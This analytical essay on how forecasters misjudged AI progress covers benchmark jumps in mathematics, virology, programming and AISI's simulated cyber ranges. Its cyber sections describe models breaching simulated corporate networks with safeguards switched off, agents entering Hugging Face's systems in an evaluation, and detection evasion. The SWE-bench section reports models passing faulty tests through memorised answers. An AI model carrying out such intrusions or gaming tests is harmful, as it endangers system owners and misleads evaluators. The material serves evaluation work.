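In biology, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025). One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, according to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from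 large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas and o3 scored 43.8% on the test, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Since o3 matched the top team within months of the survey, the participants had probably misjudged what AI could already do, as well as how fast it would improve.

Even forecasters who follow the measurements closely have underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (median), with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra then wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast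 was much too conservative, and guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours. It may never be possible to score either forecast precisely, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Target | Central forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters | Mid-2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Hypermind forecasters | Mid-2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
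| Biology experts and generalist forecasters | Before the study's release in July 2025 | AI matches top virologists | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February |
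| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

### A survey taken during a jump

The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, the best score had already passed the median forecast made before the announcement.

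The median of all the forecasts was 40%, very close to the 40.7% outcome that Epoch AI reports, but it combines forecasts made before and after the announcement. Most people who answered before the announcement were far too low, so the median of those who answered afterwards must have been at least 40%. Forecasters who had seen the jump therefore expected substantial further progress, and they were about right or slightly too optimistic.

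The results on the other benchmarks were mixed:

| Benchmark | Best score given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Predicted rise in log-odds | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Cybench (security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

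A fifth test, RE-Bench, measures machine learning research skills against a human reference score of 1. The median forecast was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13.

Most respondents had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their success in forecasting FrontierMath scores might therefore reflect a general expectation of fast progress. But those who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate across the survey than those who expected it later.

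Respondents made their largest error on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations they gave and suggested two causes. Some respondents had argued that the benchmark was hard without extrapolating from earlier scores, and others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The survey also gave an outdated best score of 35%, because its organisers did not know that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the predicted rise of 1.1 log-odds to 45% gives about 71%, so the outdated figure may account for nearly half of the 20-point error.

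### Forecasts that were too fast

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of forecasters overestimating progress on a benchmark. Some AI Digest respondents predicted scores near 90%, arguing that scores usually rise quickly to the ceiling once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

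Forecasters also expected too much from AI in the laboratory. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half of them could use AI models as well as the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of that group to complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did. For the group with only the internet, the forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. Parry, Williams and colleagues write in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. With about 77 people per group, the true success rate with AI could have been as high as 13%, but 27% would be very hard to reconcile with the result.

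Together with the forecasts for the Virology Capabilities Test, this suggests that experts underestimated what models knew about virology and overestimated how much that knowledge would help a beginner with practical work. The virology test also measures the model alone, while the trial measured people who had to use its advice. Raising every AI forecast to correct for past underestimates would have made forecasts for the trial less accurate.

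An older survey shows a similar split. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about future milestones, and progress was faster than they expected in language and slower in robotics and games. Real-world effects can also exceed forecasts. AI Digest's respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

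### Why were the forecasts wrong?

Todd blames his errors partly on averaging two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra also chose a figure between the two trends, forecasting a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, while a doubling every four months, the faster rate METR had suggested for 2024, implied about 50. On a logarithmic scale, her forecast was about a quarter of the way from the lower figure to the higher one.

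A forecaster who is unsure which of two trends will hold can reasonably put the median between them, but the range must still cover both. If Cotra had given the two trends equal chances, there would have been roughly a one-in-four chance of a horizon above 50 hours, so her 80th percentile should have been above 50 hours. She put it at 40, which left the faster trend outside her central range even though she had named it as a possibility.

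Todd's second explanation is that forecasters think in percentage points, which makes gains from a low score look smaller than they are. This could help explain why the 2021 forecast for MATH, which started from a low score, was much further off than the one for MMLU. It does not explain LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, because the experts expected progress to slow down whether measured in percentage points or in log-odds. The median expert expected the score to rise from about 7% to 14% in roughly a year. The panel's forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%, but continuing at seven points a year would have given 42%, and continuing at the same rate in log-odds would have given about 80%.

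That points to a third cause, doubt that fast progress will last. In LEAP's 2026 forecasts, the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it would reach eight hours around August 2027 on METR's trend since 2019, and around March 2027 on its faster trend since 2023. That forecast therefore implies slower growth than METR had measured over either period.

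It is reasonable to doubt that a jump will repeat. On the Firefox test, progress after Mythos Preview was about a fifth as fast as during the jump, so a forecaster who expected a repeat would have been wrong. But many of LEAP's experts seem to have expected growth to fall below even its rate before the jump.

### Specialists, superforecasters and company leaders

In a few cases, different groups answered the same question:

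| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given in 2022 to four AI results | 24.6% | 9.7% | Not available | All four occurred |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Year in which that horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Still open |
| Share of novices who complete the laboratory tasks with AI | 40% (virologists) | 16% | Not available | 5.2% |

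Specialists expected more from AI than superforecasters did. This made them less wrong on the 2022 benchmark questions, where progress was fast, and more wrong on the laboratory trial, where AI made little difference. Neither result shows that one group is better at judging AI in general, and the laboratory result is also uncertain because only 17 virologists took part. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions that FRI has settled from the 2022 tournament, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons.

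The superforecasters may be becoming less cautious. In 2026, their forecast date for an eight-hour horizon was two years earlier than the experts' date. FRI's panel also forecast progress on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. AI solved one in September 2026. This outcome alone doesn't prove that 10% was a bad forecast, but it fits the pattern of the benchmark results.

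Company leaders rarely answer the same questions as panels. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Murphy and colleagues could not match such statements directly to LEAP's questions. The closest match was a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, which experts gave a 23% chance on average and superforecasters 14%.

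Reviewers also disagree about how to judge the leaders' forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent predictions as hits or misses. By September 2026 it had settled five, four of them as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. Todd considers the leaders only slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

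Both judgements can be correct. The ledger records a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, even though that error is smaller than the four-year error of a panel whose forecast for 2030 comes true in 2026. The ledger also over-represents the most publicised predictions, which are probably bolder than average. A fair comparison would need company leaders to give quantile forecasts for the same benchmarks and dates as everyone else.

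Even forecasters known for expecting rapid progress have moved their predicted dates earlier. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the *AI 2027* team called AI's own contribution to the speedup very unexpected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

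### Do experts beat a simple trend?

The available evidence suggests that experts and forecasters do not predict jumps well. FRI compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual specialists and superforecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The comparison covers all 38 settled questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit mechanical rules, so it does not show how well the trend rule would have predicted AI benchmarks alone.

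Two benchmarks allow a rough comparison on AI. AI Digest's respondents and the statistical method of Pimpale and colleagues produced forecasts for almost the same date:

| Benchmark | Survey median, end of 2025 | Trend method with the best agent software, January 2026 | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |

The survey and the fitted curves made nearly the same errors in the same directions. On time horizons, the experts did worse than a recent trend would have. Starting from April 2026, METR's growth rate since 2023 gives an 80% horizon of about 5.8 hours at the end of the year. The experts predicted 3.4 hours, slightly below the 3.7 hours that the slower trend since 2019 would have given. Todd had predicted six hours, and judged in October that this was on track.

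These comparisons need some caution. The misses are not independent, because a forecaster who underestimates the general pace of AI will be too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. People are also more likely to write about forecasts that were badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, and most of LEAP's questions run to 2027 or later.

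Extrapolating a trend also requires earlier scores above the floor, and there may be none before a jump. In the autumn of 2024, a line through FrontierMath scores of 1% and 2% would have been little use. Expert judgement could add most in such cases, but the forecasts AI Digest's respondents made before o3 were also too low.

### AI forecasting systems

AI systems can now make forecasts, and they have improved quickly. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in 2025 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that they would catch up in late 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews other comparisons, in which professional forecasters beat AI systems in every quarter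 from mid-2024 to mid-2025. According to that review, earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters are doubtful because they came from backtests in which a model may have had access to information from after the forecast date.

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events by November 2026. These systems are also much cheaper than a human panel and can answer a question about a specific benchmark whenever a new model comes out.

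They have not shown the same skill in forecasting AI. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one within a few months. AI forecasters were also significantly worse at conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. Someone planning around a jump often needs to answer such questions, for example how high the next score will be if the developer doubles the token budget.

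## After which jumps did progress continue?

Neither experts nor fitted trends predict jumps reliably, but a forecaster can also look at what happened after earlier ones. A jump can have four outcomes:

- The test saturates, and models go on to solve harder tests in the same domain.
- The test saturates, but harder tests hold.
- The score stalls below the test's ceiling.
- Models succeed on the test, but the success doesn't carry over to practice.

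A failure to carry over to harder tests can accompany any of the other three outcomes, and whether it appears depends on which harder test one looks at. On the Firefox test, Anthropic's models went from 0.8% to 98.0% between February and September 2026. That September, OpenAI's model announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on the harder ExploitBench. On OSS-Fuzz, another harder test, where a model has to find its own flaw, Anthropic's best model still earned the top grade on only about 2% of starting points.

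### Choosing the cases

The main cases below come from mathematics, cybersecurity and programming. Each has dated scores that began near zero and a harder test in the same domain that shows whether progress continued after the jump.

These requirements favour jumps that were followed by more progress. People build harder tests where models are improving, and they remember the jumps that preceded a famous result. When scores on a test rise once and people then lose interest in it, few records remain. Three cases of continued progress therefore don't show that progress usually continues. The cases also aren't independent, because GPT-6 Astra produced leading results in both mathematics and cybersecurity.

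### FrontierMath's scores

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath on 8 November 2024 with hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The tiers need separate data series, and Our World in Data (2026), for instance, plots only Tiers 1–3.

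| Date | Model | Tiers | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best at launch | 1–3 | About 2% | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | o3 | 1–3 | About 25% | OpenAI |
| End of 2025 | Best so far | 1–3 | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | About 50% | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Best so far | 1–3 | 94% | Todd |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 13% | Epoch AI |
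| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 4 (corrected version) | 98% | OpenAI |

This is a borderline jump by the usual definition. No single release took either series from near zero to above 50%, although o3 raised the best score more than tenfold.

Some of the change in scores comes from who ran the test. In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was told that the best score was 19%, which is lower than OpenAI's figure for o3 half a year earlier. The two figures probably come from different model versions and test conditions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model in the standard set-up can run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem, and it gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise.

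OpenAI also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checks whether this access helped. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, the corresponding figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that access inflated the scores.

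### Faulty problems and the pace of progress

Errors in many of the original problems are a larger complication. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version, which fixed 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and fixed 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These changes affected 42% of the benchmark.

If a problem's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. The highest possible score on the original Tiers 1–3 could therefore have been as low as 57%, the share of problems that Epoch AI left unchanged. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would then have been close to the maximum, and part of the later rise to 94% would have come from fixing the test.

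Whether progress sped up depends on the ceiling assumed for the original test. The following table shows monthly gains in log-odds, calculated after dividing each score on the original test by an assumed ceiling. It treats the 94% as a score on the corrected test, because a score that high would have been nearly impossible on the original.

| Assumed ceiling of the original test | Launch to end of 2025 | January to mid-September 2026 |
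|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 67% (a third of problems unsolvable) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 57% (every changed problem unsolvable) | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Without any correction, progress in 2026 appears to be 1.4 times as fast as before. If a third of the problems are unsolvable, the pace hardly changed, and under the lowest assumed ceiling on scores, it slowed by almost a third. Re-running an older model on the corrected problems would settle which estimate is right. Until then, FrontierMath shows that fast progress continued, but not that it accelerated after 2025.

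Tier 4 scores weakly suggest a speed-up. If the faulty problems are treated as unsolvable, the rise from 13% to 38% is 1.8 in log-odds, and the rise from 38% to 98% is 3.3. But 98% on 43 problems is about one failure, so the true rate could be as low as 88%. In that case, the second rise would be about 1.5, slightly smaller than the first.

Tier 4 is also noisy at lower scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total.

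Progress in mathematics did accelerate when measured across more than one test, but the acceleration came earlier. Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for other models, and o3's score in December 2024 was an early sign of this faster trend. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026 the model set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 166 on the general index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, it was three or four months further ahead in mathematics than in general ability.

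### Open problems as a harder test

FrontierMath problems have known answers, and existing work sometimes contains a shortcut to them. According to Epoch AI, no model had solved one Tier 4 problem until GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Open problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers yet.

Models have passed that test too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas, and had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

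GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics when OpenAI announced its 98% score on FrontierMath on 3 September. Anyone who took a high FrontierMath score as an early warning that AI would soon contribute to mathematical research would have had little time to act on it.

A list of solved problems can't give a rate of progress, however, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Epoch AI's next benchmark addresses this with 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Burnham explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that the questions are written in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. There is no answer key that could contain errors, although someone could still translate a question into Lean incorrectly. The list includes only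 problems that no earlier model had solved, so scores start at zero, and a rapid rise would partly reflect how the problems were chosen.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In one range, The Last Ones, the model must steal data from a protected database on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

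| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | No completions, 16 steps on average | No completions |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10, 22 steps on average | No completions |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completions |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and AISI added the later results in May 2026. The difference between three and six successes in ten attempts could easily be luck. The change from no completions to several matters more. AISI later counted the April results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

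The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the Cooling Tower range, before it reached the industrial controls. Its failure on the test therefore does not necessarily show that it was weak at handling industrial systems.

In the months that followed, progress on the ranges looked as if it might stop. Mythos 5 never completed Cooling Tower, and neither the Mythos models nor Opus 5 finished the newer Doing Life range. A forecaster looking back in August at the April jump could reasonably have concluded that the harder tests were still too difficult for the models.

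The jump had also not yet spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download. GLM-5.2, the strongest one AISI had tested by July, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, but warned that this gap did not predict whether they would make the same kind of jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Zero Energy

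Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted weak route for the model to find, so the model had to discover its own.

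Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the task. The model starts on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. To succeed, it has to recover the stored form of an administrator's password for the research part of the network. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
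| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

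According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the results show a rapid advance since April. They do not show how rapid, because AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones and has not timed human attackers on Zero Energy. The five months of work on the range, which some coverage compared with the five-hour run, was the time needed to build the network, not to attack it.

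The change from no successes to complete success may not have required an unusual gain in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scores 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-6 Astra scores 166. On the Firefox test, each additional point on that index corresponded to an increase of about 0.9 in the log-odds of success. If Zero Energy's scores rise as steeply with the index, a four-point gain would raise a success rate from 14% to 86%. Nobody has measured how steeply they rise, and AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

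Results on separate skills also suggest that a smaller gain in ability produced the abrupt jump in score. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded in 94% of short network attack challenges, and GPT-6 Astra in 100%. At 94% per step, a chain of 50 steps would succeed about 5% of the time. Zero Energy is a different test, but small differences in reliability compound over a long attack in the same way.

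Success rates can't separate the two Astra models, because with so few runs the true rate of either could be anywhere above roughly 72% to 74%. Time and cost can still show progress after a test saturates. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 64% less time than its predecessor's and cost 61% less, although the models came out less than three months apart. This single comparison can't show whether efficiency is improving faster than before. AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The cyber range results alone support continued progress, but the case for acceleration depends mostly on AISI's time horizons for shorter tasks.

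### How far does the cyber result carry over?

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user of GPT-6.2 Astra can do. AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models effectively started with access to the network, which makes Zero Energy a weaker test of breaking in. This matters less for comparison with the earlier ranges, which also assume that the attacker already has access. AISI plans to test attacks with and without initial access separately in the next version.

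The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding. AISI had turned off one of Windows's defences for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to navigate.

The missing defenders matter because avoiding detection is the skill that improved least. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges published in June, likewise found that agents triggered decoys and left warning signals when defences were active, and that they were unstable from one run to the next. The finding about instability no longer holds for the Astra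 models, at least on Zero Energy, but their results don't show whether they would trigger decoys or leave warning signals against active defences.

Models' success on tests has carried over to real systems in at least some cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. But how well models perform against an alert defender remains largely unmeasured.

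### Programming and computer use

Outside mathematics and cybersecurity, the closest case is LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). According to Todd's figure, the best score rose from one of 15 problems to eight in late 2025, which barely meets the definition of a jump. With eight successes in 15, the true rate could be between about 27% and 79%.

AI models also improved at longer programming tasks. They completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by the time of AISI's trends report. Opus 4.6 later solved most of METR's longest software tasks at least some of the time. These are ordinary engineering tasks rather than harder contest problems, so they test whether models kept improving at programming as a whole more than whether they kept improving at solving contest problems.

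After the jump on LiveCodeBench Pro, progress continued at roughly its existing pace. METR's shortest doubling time for software horizons in January 2026 was 2.9 months, and its November estimate was 3.6 months, so these figures show no sign of faster growth. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic covers well-specified tasks in general.

Computer use had the same outcome, but more gradually. The best score on OSWorld nearly tripled during 2025, but it started at 24.5%, too high for the rise to count as a jump. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI measured scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The gain is only 0.3 in log-odds, but the average time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. A forecaster tracking only the success rate would have missed most of the improvement.

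## After which jumps did progress stall?

Driving is the clearest case in which machines suddenly passed a hard test and then took many years to become useful. Several later AI cases only looked like stalls, because the test had faults or its designers had replaced it with a harder one. Current models may have a real weakness in work that depends on judgement, but researchers have only begun to measure it.

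### Driverless vehicles

On 13 March 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles through the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, none of the 15 finalists completed the route, so nobody won the $1 million prize. The second race, on 8 October 2005, covered 132 miles with a ten-hour limit. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them in under seven and a half hours. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes. A writer for Defense Industry Daily had not expected a winner before 2010.

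The success rate rose from 0% to 22%, short of the majority required for a jump. But the best vehicle in the first race failed to finish, while the best in the second finished with three hours to spare. Luck may explain part of the rise in the success rate. If the vehicles in both races had been equally capable, all five successes would have come in the second race about 7% of the time. The 22% also counts only the 23 vehicles that started in 2005, already a select group from the 195 teams that entered (DARPA, 2014).

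DARPA then set a harder task, the Urban Challenge, in 2007. The Pentagon hoped to have driverless vehicles in the field by 2015, according to InternetNews' *Stanford's Stanley Wins Off-Road Prize*. Companies first offered the public rides without a human driver more than a decade after Stanley's win. Progress was slow but did not stop, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

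One cause of the delay is that a service on public roads has to be far more reliable than a race winner. Suppose a vehicle has a constant risk of failure per mile. A 22% chance of finishing 132 miles then means one failure about every 86 miles. The same formula shows what the race would have measured as vehicles improved:

| Average distance between failures | Chance of finishing 132 miles |
|---|---|
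| 86 miles | 22% |
| 1,000 miles | 88% |
| 10,000 miles | 98.7% |
| 100,000 miles | 99.87% |
| 1,000,000 miles | 99.99% |

The race would have been saturated once vehicles averaged about 10,000 miles between failures. A taxi service that can tolerate only one serious failure per million miles would still need vehicles 100 times as reliable, and that improvement would raise the score by little more than one percentage point.

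Going from 86 miles to a million takes 13.5 doublings. That would take more than 22 years at one doubling every 20 months, the rate METR found for Tesla's self-driving software, or four and a half years at one doubling every four months. These figures only illustrate the scale of the problem, because METR measured a different system two decades later, and a breakdown in the desert differs from an accident on a road.

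The remaining problem was also of a harder kind, because a vehicle on city streets has to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do. The race results cannot show how much of the delay came from this and how much from the need for reliability.

A forecaster should therefore ask how often a system can fail and still be useful to its user. An attacker needs only one success, but a taxi company has to prevent almost every serious failure, so even a score of 98% is very weak evidence that a system is reliable enough to drive a taxi.

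### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tasks

In February 2026, progress seemed to have slowed on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter on tdo's forum thread had already cited a score of 75% as evidence that AI was well behind the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario.

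OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark itself. The benchmark has 500 problems, each with hidden tests that a model's fix must pass. OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve 138 of them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these problems and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details missing from the description. In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

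The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%. That ceiling changes the apparent rate of progress a great deal:

| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds at 74.9% | Log-odds at 80.9% | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.09 | 1.44 | 0.35 |
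| 83.6% | 2.15 | 3.40 | 1.25 |

With the lower ceiling, models improved more than three times as fast as the raw scores suggest. That ceiling is below the 88% that AI Digest's respondents forecast and the 85% in *AI 2027*, so those forecasters may have misjudged the test as well as the models.

A model can still score above 83.6%, because it can pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description does not call for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%.

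Other companies' models had the same problem. A further test used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. The score therefore misses some real progress because of the faulty tests and includes some false progress because of memorised answers, and the score alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

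OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of these problems were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The gain is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that programming ability had not stalled.

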